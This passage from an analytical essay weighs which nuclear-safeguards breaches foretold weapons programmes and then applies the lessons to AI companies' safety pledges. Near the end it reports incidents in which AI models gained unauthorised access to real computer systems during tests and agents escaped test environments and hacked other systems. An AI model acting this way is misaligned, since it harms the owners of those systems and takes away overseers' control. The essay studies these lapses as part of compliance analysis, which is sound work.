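| Taiwan | None | Yes | No | American pressure |

Syria is the hardest country to classify. UNIDIR counts four of the five Middle Eastern cases as weapons development, which must mean all but Egypt. The Syrian site's similarity to Yongbyon supports including Syria, though Syria would also have needed a plant to extract the plutonium. If Syria is included, five of the six states with findings had a weapons programme at some point.

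The result also depends on which cases we count. The Board sent only four to the Security Council for action, and sent the Romanian and Libyan cases for information.

| Cases counted | Built a weapon | Had a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Four sent to the Security Council for action | 1 (25%) | 4 (100%) |
| Six formal findings | 1 (17%) | 5 (83%) |
| Eight reported to the Board | 1 (13%) | 5 (63%) |

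The right-hand column would have been the useful one for a government deciding in 1993 whether North Korea was hiding something. The figures in the middle column are much lower, and a government would have needed those to plan for a nuclear-armed neighbour.

One in six is still far above the average for treaty members. Of the NPT's 191 parties, 186 promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and only North Korea, about 0.5 per cent of that group, later built a bomb. A state with a formal finding was therefore roughly 30 times as likely to build a weapon as the average member. This ratio is fragile because it depends on one country. If the Agreed Framework had lasted, the rate would be zero in both groups, and if Iraq had finished its bomb in the 1990s, the rate after a finding would be one in three.

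Six cases would be too few to measure a rate well even if they were a random sample. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 1 to 64 per cent for one success in six tries, and from 36 to more than 99 per cent for five. The intervals overlap, so the sample is barely large enough to show that programmes are more common than bombs, which must be true because a bomb requires a programme.

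A more serious problem with using findings as warnings is that most came too late. When the Board acted, Ceauşescu was dead, Libya had already renounced its programme, Iran had halted its coordinated weapons work two years earlier, and Syria's reactor had been destroyed almost four years earlier. Iraq had lost a war and was under orders to disarm. Only North Korea clearly had an active weapons effort that its government still controlled. The 83 per cent therefore mostly measures how often the Board's findings concerned states with a weapons programme in their past, and is little help in predicting what such states will do next.

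### How politics and suspicion shaped the list

The size of a breach did not determine whether the Board made a finding. Romania's 100 milligrams of plutonium led to one, while South Korea's work on both enrichment and plutonium did not. The finding against Romania embarrassed only its former regime. South Korea was an American ally and a party to the talks on North Korea's weapons, and it reportedly lobbied hard in Washington against being classed with North Korea and Iran. American officials were divided. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, suggested reporting South Korea to the Security Council, and some suspected he wanted to make it easier to report Iran.

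Goldschmidt thinks South Korea and Egypt were both plainly in non-compliance. He thinks the Board probably treated Egypt leniently because it had just been lenient with South Korea and did not want to equate Egypt with Iran. He proposed that the Board retroactively declare both cases non-compliance and send them to the Security Council for information. Findlay thinks this is unlikely to happen and defends the Board's flexibility. If the Board had followed Goldschmidt's advice, the share of non-compliance findings that led to a bomb would have fallen from one in six to one in eight, even though no country would have behaved differently.

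Politics also affected which states voted for a finding. The resolution on Syria passed by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia argued that the reactor no longer existed and so threatened nobody. That is a reasonable argument about danger, but it is irrelevant to whether Syria had broken its agreement.

Weapons programmes probably make up a larger share of known breaches than of all breaches, because of how breaches are discovered. According to UNIDIR, ordinary inspections exposed only the North Korean and Egyptian cases. Romania, South Korea and Libya reported themselves, and outside information exposed Iraq, Iran and Syria. Intelligence agencies and exile groups look hardest at governments they already suspect of wanting a bomb, so an undeclared experiment in a country nobody suspects may never be discovered.

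Only one of the six states with safeguards findings built a weapon, partly because of foreign intervention. Israel bombed Syria's reactor before it could operate, a war interrupted Iraq's crash effort, and Britain and the United States negotiated an end to Libya's programme. If all three countries had otherwise succeeded, four of the six would have built weapons. That number is probably too high, since Libya was a long way from a bomb, but without intervention the total could easily have been more than one.

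These biases do not cancel out. Selective discovery makes a breach look like stronger evidence of a weapons programme than it is. Because other governments often intervene, programmes also look less likely to succeed than they might be if left alone. Applying the one-in-six figure to a new case therefore assumes that governments will intervene about as often, and as successfully, as in the past.

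### Failings that seldom become public

The eight cases are only the breaches that the IAEA considered serious enough for a special report to the Board. Each year it also sends member states a confidential survey of how safeguards are working, and publishes a summary. The full surveys for 2013 and 2014 leaked, and Findlay used them to describe the ordinary failings.

Safeguards breaches were very common. In 2013, 55 states with Additional Protocols submitted a total of 503 declarations late, and 1,202 declarations from 48 states had never arrived. Many of the worst offenders were small, poor countries with no nuclear facilities. But 42 per cent of Denmark's reports were late, as were 87 per cent of New Zealand's and all of Venezuela's. Uzbekistan had failed to declare small amounts of nuclear material and some minor activities. The IAEA saw no proliferation concern, and by the next year Uzbekistan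 had settled most of the issues.

Some of the failings sound much worse. Several states delayed inspectors, restricted what they could do, or did not let them take environmental samples. Several failed to provide early designs of new facilities, as required by the rule that Iran stopped following in 2007. The IAEA did not name these states, even in the confidential text, so outsiders cannot find out what the states did next or compare them with Iran.

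Including such failings would change the results greatly. Suppose we added 50 states with late paperwork or minor obstruction to the eight known cases, and none of them had sought a bomb. The share of violators that built one would drop from 13 per cent to less than 2, and the share with a weapons programme from 63 per cent to 9. These figures would be a better guide to whether *minor* violations predict defection, because most of the six formal findings concerned serious violations.

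No natural threshold separates the two kinds of breach. When Hans Blix was leading UN inspections in Iraq, a television interviewer asked him how much obstruction he would report. Blix said that one flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car was an accident, but that two or three on the same trip might be serious. He drew the line "somewhere between one and two" when the interviewer asked where it was.

A sound statistical test would need a complete list of breaches, including routine ones, and would track violators and members with clean records for the same number of years. The secrecy of the annual surveys makes such a test harder, and that secrecy may be growing. After the survey for 2013 leaked, the next one omitted the column showing each country's share of late reports. Kaplow's analysis of violations of the non-proliferation regime addresses a different question, whether breaches by some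 states lead others to commit their own.

### Bombs built outside the treaty

India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT. South Africa built several in the late 1970s and the 1980s, ended the programme in 1989 and joined the treaty in 1991, after it had begun dismantling the weapons. When they built their weapons, none of the four had promised to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, so building them did not breach a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

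In September 1981 the IAEA's director general told its Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one power reactor in India and one in Pakistan. The problem arose in Pakistan because the country had begun to make its own fuel, which was not under safeguards, and India had a similar problem. He stressed that he was not reporting a breach, and both governments later agreed to additional safeguards at the plants. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998. Both states turned out to have serious weapons programmes, but the agency had identified a gap in its own coverage rather than a violation that could be counted.

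Of the five countries known or believed to have built their own nuclear weapons outside the group that the NPT recognises, only North Korea was ever found non-compliant. A forecaster who relied on such findings would have missed the other four. The treaty's low rate of defection also partly reflects who joined it. Governments determined to keep the option of a bomb could stay out, as these four did at the time, and most that signed had less interest in building one.

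## Which features of a breach helped analysts judge intent?

Past cases give an analyst a starting estimate of how often a breach leads to a bomb. To improve that estimate in a new case, the analyst needs features that are more common among states with weapons plans than among other states. In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), Carlson proposed several such features and scored seven states on them, including five that the IAEA's Board had found in non-compliance.

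| Feature | Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Romania | South Korea and Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared production of fissile material | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Possible weapons-related work | 5 of 5 (only planned in Romania) | 0 of 2 |
| Intention to scale up production | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Obstruction of inspectors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

Undeclared production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) did not separate the two groups at all, although Egypt had only dissolved tiny irradiated samples. An intention to scale up separated them perfectly, but identifying it already requires a judgement about intent. Obstruction is easier to observe, but it would not have identified Libya, which cooperated once it had given up its weapons programme. Whether a state counts as obstructive also depends on when the analyst looks. Carlson records no obstruction by South Korea, which cooperated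 after its disclosure in 2004 but had earlier refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre.

Seven states are too few to test these features, and the Board had weighed similar ones when it made its findings. The wider record, including Germany and the Soviet Union, allows a better test.

### Concealment and cover stories

Concealment was a good indicator of intent in North Korea, which disguised two probable waste stores shortly before inspectors arrived. It misled analysts in Iraq, which kept hiding papers and equipment after destroying its weapons. NIPP points out that Iraq was most successful at hiding that its banned weapons were mostly gone. A government that hides things fears what inspectors would learn, but it may be protecting old lies rather than current work. Concealment is therefore stronger evidence about a state that nobody has yet caught than about one already under sanctions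 for earlier offences.

Openness is also ambiguous evidence of intent. Egypt's scientists had published some of their undeclared experiments, which suggested that the government was not hiding a weapons project. Goldschmidt objects that if publication counts as an excuse, a state with a secret programme could publish something about its experiments and later claim that it failed to report them by oversight. States could exploit such a rule, but publication is still mildly reassuring because it risks exposure. IAEA staff discovered the Egyptian work by reading about it.

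False cover stories have a similar record. They show that a breach was deliberate, but not what it was for. The Soviet story about contaminated meat at Sverdlovsk hid a real biological weapons programme, while the story about space tracking at Krasnoyarsk hid an early-warning radar on a cheap site. NIPP considers it unproven that the site was chosen for its cost and thinks Moscow may also have wanted a basis for a nationwide defence, although no such defence followed.

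These signs also tend to occur together, because a government that decides to hide something will often conceal the evidence, invent a cover story and obstruct inspectors. Analysts should therefore treat them as a single clue.

### What the breach was good for, and who approved it

How much a breach contributed to the banned capability was a better guide, especially to timing. Russia's illegal missile tests produced the weapon that the INF Treaty banned. But Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which completed nearly all the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and then went no further for four years. A breach's contribution mainly shows how quickly a state could defect if it chose to.

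This is still valuable, because estimates of capability can be steadier than estimates of intent. In 2007, American intelligence analysts greatly revised their estimate of Iran's intentions but barely changed their estimate of its capabilities, according to *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2008).

The amount of material involved is a poor measure of how much a breach could contribute to a weapons program. Goldschmidt argues that Egypt's breach, like Iran's, was not minor, noting that Egypt failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, while Iran used only 1.6 kilograms of another, uranium hexafluoride, to test its centrifuges. But Iran's smaller quantity was more worrying because Iran was using it to develop machines that could make material for a bomb.

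Approval by leaders is relevant to judging intent, since a scientist acting alone cannot take a country out of a treaty, but it does not prove that the leaders plan to defect. Saddam Hussein personally set Iraq's scientists to work on a bomb, while South Korea's government said it had known nothing of its scientists' experiments, and inspectors found no programme behind them. However, senior Soviet officials approved the Krasnoyarsk radar site without planning a breakout, as far as the documents show, and Gustav Stresemann approved many German violations without renouncing Versailles. Approval is also difficult to establish in time, because any government can deny knowledge of a breach. The Soviet defence minister's part in choosing the Krasnoyarsk site became known only through memoirs.

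### Correction, repetition and changed incentives

South Korea corrected its declarations after its breaches came to light, and no weapons effort followed. Iran showed how a state can use cooperation to avoid penalties. In 2007 Gary Samore, a former White House official, told RFE/RL that Iran was trying to delay the next sanctions resolution by offering to work with inspectors, and that the Security Council's permanent members had postponed it until September in response. According to World Politics Review's *Iran Nuclear Offer Another Stalling Tactic*, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, interpreted a later Iranian offer of "full supervision" the same way.

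Correcting a breach is more convincing when the state gives inspectors something that could expose continued cheating. After December 2003, Libya gave them prompt access to places, people and documents beyond what its agreements required. A promise of future cooperation made a few weeks before a vote is much less convincing, because a state that was still cheating could easily make one.

Repetition was a good guide to intent in Germany, whose army evaded Versailles year after year because it had never accepted the treaty, but a misleading one in Egypt. Goldschmidt concedes that none of Egypt's failures would probably have justified a special report to the Board by itself, but argues that their number and duration did. Inspectors nevertheless found no evidence of a weapons programme. Sloppiness could explain Egypt's breaches, whereas Germany's all helped it prepare to rearm.

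A change in what a state would gain by defecting may give warning even when there is no breach. Iraq planned to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel only after its invasion of Kuwait had brought it close to war, and an analyst watching its inspection record would have seen no sign of the plan. But incentives can also mislead. Russia was at war from 2022 and had shut out American inspectors, yet the United States found no large-scale build-up above New START's limits in 2024.

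The NIPP study argues that unequal stakes may be the most important cause of non-compliance, because violators often care more about breaking a rule than others care about enforcing it. It also finds that governments are more likely to break agreements that others forced on them. The study acknowledges that its sample may be skewed, since all four cases were violations, and it mentions an imposed settlement that lasted, the disarmament of West Germany after 1945.

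Of these signs, contribution and incentives were the most reliable. A war or a neighbour's new missiles are harder for a state to hide than its own laboratory. Concealment and cover stories were the least reliable when analysts treated them as evidence of a particular plan, even though they can look like proof of guilt.

### Should inspectors judge intent at all?

Since even the better signs are unreliable, some specialists would rather not judge breaches by intent. Acton argued in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009) that IAEA inspectors do not and cannot assess intentions. He wrote that emphasising intent draws governments into unresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities and makes decisive action less likely.

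Acton had made the case more fully in Arms Control Wonk's *Two cheers for the NIE* (2007). Whether a state broke its safeguards agreement is hard to establish but fairly objective, while its motive is much harder to prove because it may be only an idea in its leaders' heads. If governments wait for proof of a plan to build a bomb, they will almost never enforce the rules. Acton therefore wanted the violation itself to trigger an international response. The Americans had found that Iran had stopped weapons work, and he worried that Iran would treat this finding as an acquittal. President Ahmadinejad had already called it a "great victory".

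Acton later found the same idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which he quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009). The report, a 1946 American plan, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. This would have made inspectors' task easier because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

The comparison is limited because the 1946 plan would have barred countries from building their own plants for making bomb material, so the existence of one would have been a warning in itself, while the NPT lets members enrich uranium if they declare it. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), by an international group of experts, notes that Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had enrichment plants under safeguards, and that "the question of intent" set Iran apart. Under other treaties, the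 purpose of an activity determines whether it is legal. A laboratory may grow anthrax for a vaccine but not for a weapon, so inspectors cannot judge its compliance without asking what the anthrax is for.

Governments also have to decide which breach to worry about first. Acton (2008) considered a secret centrifuge plant more serious than diverting a couple of fuel pellets for a laboratory experiment, but thought it hard to rank breaches consistently without considering intent. In *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009), he proposed that NPT members agree to presume that the most serious deliberate breaches of safeguards also violated the ban on making nuclear weapons. This partly avoids the problem, because although somebody would still have to show that the breach was deliberate, evidence that officials knew what they were doing is easier to find than evidence of why they did it.

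The IAEA has sometimes left a state's intent unclear. Acton (2008) noted that the agency discussed at length why Iran had tried to isolate polonium-210, which can help trigger a nuclear explosion but also has civilian uses. The agency then closed the question because Iran's account of its actions was consistent, but it reached no conclusion about motive.

It would be sensible for inspectors to report what a state did and for governments to judge what it meant. A breach could then lead to more inspections without proof of motive, while governments would consider intent before choosing a harsher response. But governments may then set their own standards. New Paradigms Forum's *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* compares American compliance reports from 2005 and 2010, between which the treaty did not change, and argues that the second watered down the first's careful reading of what it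 means to "manufacture" a nuclear weapon.

### Weighing everything about a country

To answer this question, the IAEA uses its state-level approach, which it developed after its failure in Iraq. Its analysts evaluate a country as a whole instead of applying the same checks to every similar building. They combine the country's declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. They then work out the technically possible routes to material for a bomb and plan inspections to cover them.

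The same breach is much more alarming in a state that already seemed likely to have a weapons programme, so analysts who treated all breaches alike would ignore most of what they knew.

Analysts' starting estimates may be prejudices. The GCSP group warned that no objective measure of intent exists, and that a government could use compliance concerns to pursue unrelated political aims. It wrote that whether others regard a state as "friendly" already affects such judgements and creates double standards. Beginning in 2012, Russia and several other IAEA members raised similar concerns about the agency's state-level approach. The agency replied in 2014 with a list of objective factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and its cooperation with inspectors. It also said that identifying a possible route to a bomb did not mean it had judged that the state intended to take it.

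Choosing where to inspect can also bias the analysis. If two honest states each make ten minor errors, and inspectors check 80 per cent of the activities in the state they distrust and 20 per cent in the other, they should find about eight errors in the first and two in the second. An analyst who forgets the difference in effort will conclude that the distrusted state is four times as careless, and may send still more inspectors there. Analysts can correct for this by comparing errors found per inspection and by checking some trusted states just as thoroughly.

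Another objection is legal. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) denies that Iran's safeguards agreement authorises the IAEA to verify that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. It adds that decisions by the IAEA's Board cannot settle what the agreement means. If this objection prevailed, inspectors would go back to checking mainly what governments chose to show them, which is how they missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s.

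### Report, punish or repair?

Goldschmidt wants to leave the Board less room to treat friendly states leniently. He proposed that any special report on a country by the IAEA's director general should count as a report of non-compliance unless the director general states otherwise. The Board could still send a cooperative state's case to the Security Council for information only. He cites Libya as proof that referral need not harm a state. Within four years of its referral, the United States had removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Libya had won a seat on the Security Council.

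Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, proposed further steps for states that resist. The Security Council would agree in advance to respond to any finding of non-compliance, if the agency asked, with a resolution giving inspectors wider powers and suspending the state's nuclear fuel work. If the state did not comply within 60 days, the Council would meet at once to consider sanctions, although the permanent members would keep their vetoes.

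Goldschmidt's main evidence is Iran. In November 2003 it had no working plant to make the uranium gas that centrifuges need, and no operating centrifuge plant at Natanz. By the time the Council adopted a binding resolution in December 2006, he says, the situation was practically irreversible. But European diplomacy had kept parts of the programme suspended for some of those years, and the later sanctions, by his own account, did not stop Iran. North Korea is a harder case for him, because prompt reporting helps only if someone is ready to act on it. The Board reported North Korea within weeks of its refusal to admit inspectors in 1993, yet the Council took no binding action until after the nuclear test of October 2006.

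Carlson rejects what he calls Goldschmidt's "rigid approach". He thinks that referring cases with no bearing on peace to the Security Council would trivialise non-compliance, and that the Board can use judgement without being political. The two differ less in practice, since Goldschmidt would let inspectors decide when accumulated delays and unanswered questions warrant a special report, and Carlson wants published guidelines to make the Board more predictable.

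NIPP puts more weight on preparing penalties. It recommends that the United States identify likely violations and its responses before signing an agreement, with help from a "red team" of officials who imagine how the other side might cheat. It also warns against threats that the government will not carry out. Its cases are better evidence for preparation than for penalties. Only one of the four, the Krasnoyarsk radar, ended in restored compliance without war, and the study finds no penalties or inducements designed to bring that about. It credits steady American pressure and Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations. In Iraq, the 1998 air strikes reduced cooperation.

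The GCSP group prefers to start with clarification and repair. Inspectors and their hosts would settle what they could on the spot and refer the rest to private consultations and the treaty's own bodies, with the Security Council as the last resort. The commission for the first START treaty produced more than 100 agreements and joint statements in this way. Clarification can also stop a false alarm. In August 1997, instruments detected a small tremor near Russia's Arctic nuclear test site, and some officials feared a secret explosion. American and Russian officials consulted, obtained more data and concluded that it was an earthquake.

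The group warns against unlimited patience because leaving small problems alone creates a "permissive atmosphere" for serious breaches. Fred Iklé made a similar argument about impunity. Letting a state repair a breach also gives a cheat time, as Iraq showed when it admitted only what inspectors had already discovered.

Governments' responses to a breach depend heavily on its size and on who committed it. Under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, large breaches have generally brought the response the treaty prescribed, while small ones have brought consultation even where the treaty called for something sterner. The Security Council's permanent members and their allies have largely escaped punishment. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. The other parties to the treaty let them finish late, which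 Russia did in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In 2017 Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution on chemical attacks in Syria, its ally. An analyst therefore should not infer from a lack of punishment that a breach was harmless.

### When the response changes the outcome

A warning is useful because governments can act on it, but their action makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right. Suppose 100 states commit a serious breach, and 40 would go on to a major defection if nobody responded. Governments respond to all 100 and stop 30 of the 40, so ten defect. Someone counting only the outcomes would conclude that 90 of the 100 warnings were false alarms, when the true number was 60.

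Punishment can also make a false alarm look correct. If punishment drove five of the 60 harmless states to defect, 15 states would defect in all, and the warnings about those five would seem accurate only because somebody had acted on them. North Korea in 2002 may partly be an example. Its enrichment work was real, but it restarted its plutonium reactor only after the United States had stopped the oil shipments.

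Separate forecasts for action and inaction reduce the confusion, but only one of the two can be tested. Claims about what a state is already doing are easier to check. Israel's bombing made it impossible to learn whether Syria would have built a bomb, but inspectors could still conclude that the ruined building had very likely been a reactor. Libya handed over its centrifuges, which confirmed that it had been trying to enrich uranium.

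## What can this record teach about AI developers' safety pledges?

AI companies have promised to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. They have since broken some of these promises and rewritten others. Outsiders face a similar problem to the one governments faced over Krasnoyarsk and Yongbyon, but with much less history to learn from. For an AI developer, a major defection would be training or releasing a model that its own rules treat as too dangerous, while a late report would be a minor violation.

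### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, publish a report on each significant new model, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries went further. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

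That last promise most resembles a treaty's core obligation. Most of the others are working rules that help outsiders check whether a company keeps it. But each company writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic, which calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework", put three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

Companies often fall short of these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their disclosures. The average score was little more than half the available marks, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their weights. These figures overstate the failings, because a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero. Even so, an analyst who treated every shortfall as a warning would be worried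 about nearly the whole industry.

### Late reports and a missed deadline

Anthropic itself reported one of the smallest lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of safety evaluations three days later than its policy required, and said it had used the time to improve them. Outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise. A company that looks for its own lapses and publishes them will have more on record than one that does neither, so simply counting lapses would make the more open company look worse.

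Google's lapse affected the public more directly. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the safety report it had promised for significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. It published a short report about three weeks later, but some outside experts said it had too little detail for them to judge the risks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

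The signs of intent that helped in treaty cases mostly point to an innocent or convenient breach here. Google did not hide the missing report, it corrected the lapse fairly quickly, and the delay did not make the model more capable. But people were using the model before they could read about its risks, and Google's explanation would excuse the same delay next time, because a company can call almost any release experimental. The lapse suggests that Google would not delay a launch to finish paperwork, but it is poor evidence about what Google would do if its tests found a serious danger.

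xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a deadline that mattered more. It published only a draft framework in February 2025, which applied to unspecified future models, and said it would issue a revised version within three months. The deadline of 10 May passed without an announcement. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and it published the finished framework on 20 August.

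A safety framework contains the thresholds outsiders could use to judge whether a company is keeping its core promise. xAI released Grok 4, a major model, before publishing its framework, so no one could yet say which of its rules applied. North Korea's overdue safeguards agreement caused a similar, much more serious problem. But xAI did eventually publish the framework, and the delay doesn't show that Grok 4 would have failed it. A small company in a hurry could easily have published late without planning to evade its own rules.

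### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new research team that would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups, without saying how much computing power they would get.

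OpenAI worded the pledge loosely, without saying how it would measure the fifth or divide it over the four years. That period does not end until July 2027, so a lawyer could argue that the company still has time to deliver.

The refusals are still better evidence of priorities than a late report, because they came from managers, happened more than once, and concerned the resource that OpenAI most needed for its products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Fortune article to support its statement that leading companies have in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety. It blames the shortage of rules and of ways to verify compliance. An analyst could reasonably have expected OpenAI to underfund other long-term safety work when it competed with products. It would have been a much bigger step to conclude that OpenAI would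 release a model it knew to be dangerous, because the consequences for the company would be much worse.

### When a company rewrites the promise

An AI company that misses a reporting deadline still owes the report, but one that rewrites its pledge is no longer bound by the original, even if nobody has yet caught it breaking any commitment. Iran did something similar in 2007, when it unilaterally stopped following the rule on early notice of new nuclear facilities. States normally need each other's consent to change a treaty, but AI companies can change their frameworks on their own.

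On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the stronger security standard that its policy required for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the systems that hold the model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. It listed the amendment publicly and described it as a clarification of scope. Critics thought Anthropic had weakened the requirement because the company was not going to meet it.

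The timing is the most worrying part because the change relaxed a requirement just before Anthropic had to meet it. Leaders must approve changes to the policy, so a team's carelessness cannot explain this one. But a company often learns that a standard is badly written only when it tries to apply it, and stopping a determined insider is very hard. The change is good evidence that Anthropic would adjust a demanding rule rather than delay a launch over it. It is much less clear whether Anthropic would do the same with a rule whose breach risked a catastrophe.

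Time reported that Anthropic dropped the core promise of its safety policy in February 2026. Since 2023 it had pledged not to train a more dangerous model unless it already had adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. OpenAI had adopted a milder condition in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

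Anthropic made both changes openly. It explained its reasons to a journalist and publishes marked-up copies of its policy, so its conduct is closer to Russia's announced suspension of New START than to Russia's concealment of its illegal cruise missile. This openness counts in the company's favour, but it does not restore the promise. Anthropic had said it might not stop unilaterally, so a forecaster who had relied on it to do so should have lowered the estimated chance of that at once, without needing to infer hidden motives.

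A later change is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among recent changes to the policy. The company was then close to crossing that threshold. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, Anthropic had written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and by 10 November had changed this to "has met". The item also cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy just before its shares began trading.

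Companies have good reason to revise a threshold as they approach it, because they understand the danger better by then. That is also when they have the strongest reason to weaken it. An analyst can distinguish the two by applying the old wording to the new model. The revision mattered if the old wording would have required the company to act earlier or do more. Otherwise, it was probably minor. Anthropic eventually declared its threshold met, which it would have had little reason to do if it had rewritten the threshold to avoid ever meeting it.

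### Why a company is not a small state

Unlike a treaty, which binds rivals, a safety pledge usually binds only the company that makes it. If Anthropic stops training and OpenAI does not, Anthropic loses customers and someone else may build the dangerous model anyway. A company can drop a pledge while still sincerely wanting everyone to keep it. The closest case in arms control is a state that leaves a treaty because a neighbour never joined. Dropping a pledge is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than leaving a treaty, although it may be just as dangerous.

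Companies write their own promises, so they can choose ones that are easy to keep. Downs and his colleagues made this objection about shallow treaties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards, and to match what outside participants in its bug bounty programme could find. This was a real research problem, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence that it would solve it. But Anthropic chose the goal, the test and the deadline, and then judged the result itself.

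Investors put pressure on AI developers that few governments face in the same form. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the returns on safety spending were unclear and that it needed to keep releasing new models to compete, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Three former employees and two other people told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision.

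Those interviews also show an advantage that outsiders have over the analysts who watched Iraq. An Iraqi scientist who talked to foreigners risked his life, whereas Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters two months later. Anthropic also has a published policy for staff to report breaches of its framework, with protection against retaliation. If a company with thousands of employees were secretly ignoring its central safety rule, there is a fair chance that somebody would say so. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they warn that the programmes' value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. They also cite a report that an AI company had suppressed whistleblowers. Silence from staff is therefore only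 mildly reassuring.

Inspectors would have much less to measure in an AI company than in a missile factory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The INF Treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can show in the same way that a model is safe. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, so a rule may be out of date before negotiators agree on it.

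Baker and colleagues divide checking compliance with AI rules into two tasks that would be familiar to an IAEA inspector: confirming that a company used its declared computers as it said, and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. They list six possible methods, from security features built into chips to interviews with staff. They think states would need relatively little preparation to start using the methods that rely on people, but that cheats will probably be able to get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work.

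For now, outsiders rely mostly on what companies tell them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company called the incidents a failure of operational security and also blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It described changes to its practices and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incidents exposed a danger, but they were accidents and did not clearly break any pledge, so a list of broken promises could omit them.

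The record of AI safety pledges also has no equivalent yet of the eight safeguards cases that reached the IAEA's Board, let alone of the ordinary breaches that made up the missing comparison group. Only about 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments, and none has admitted to releasing a model that its own framework forbade. Nobody can calculate how often a late report leads to a major defection because there are no known major defections to count.

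### What the law adds

Some of the promises are now legal duties. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

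The European Commission can do more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including this kind of testing, so its reach is uncertain.

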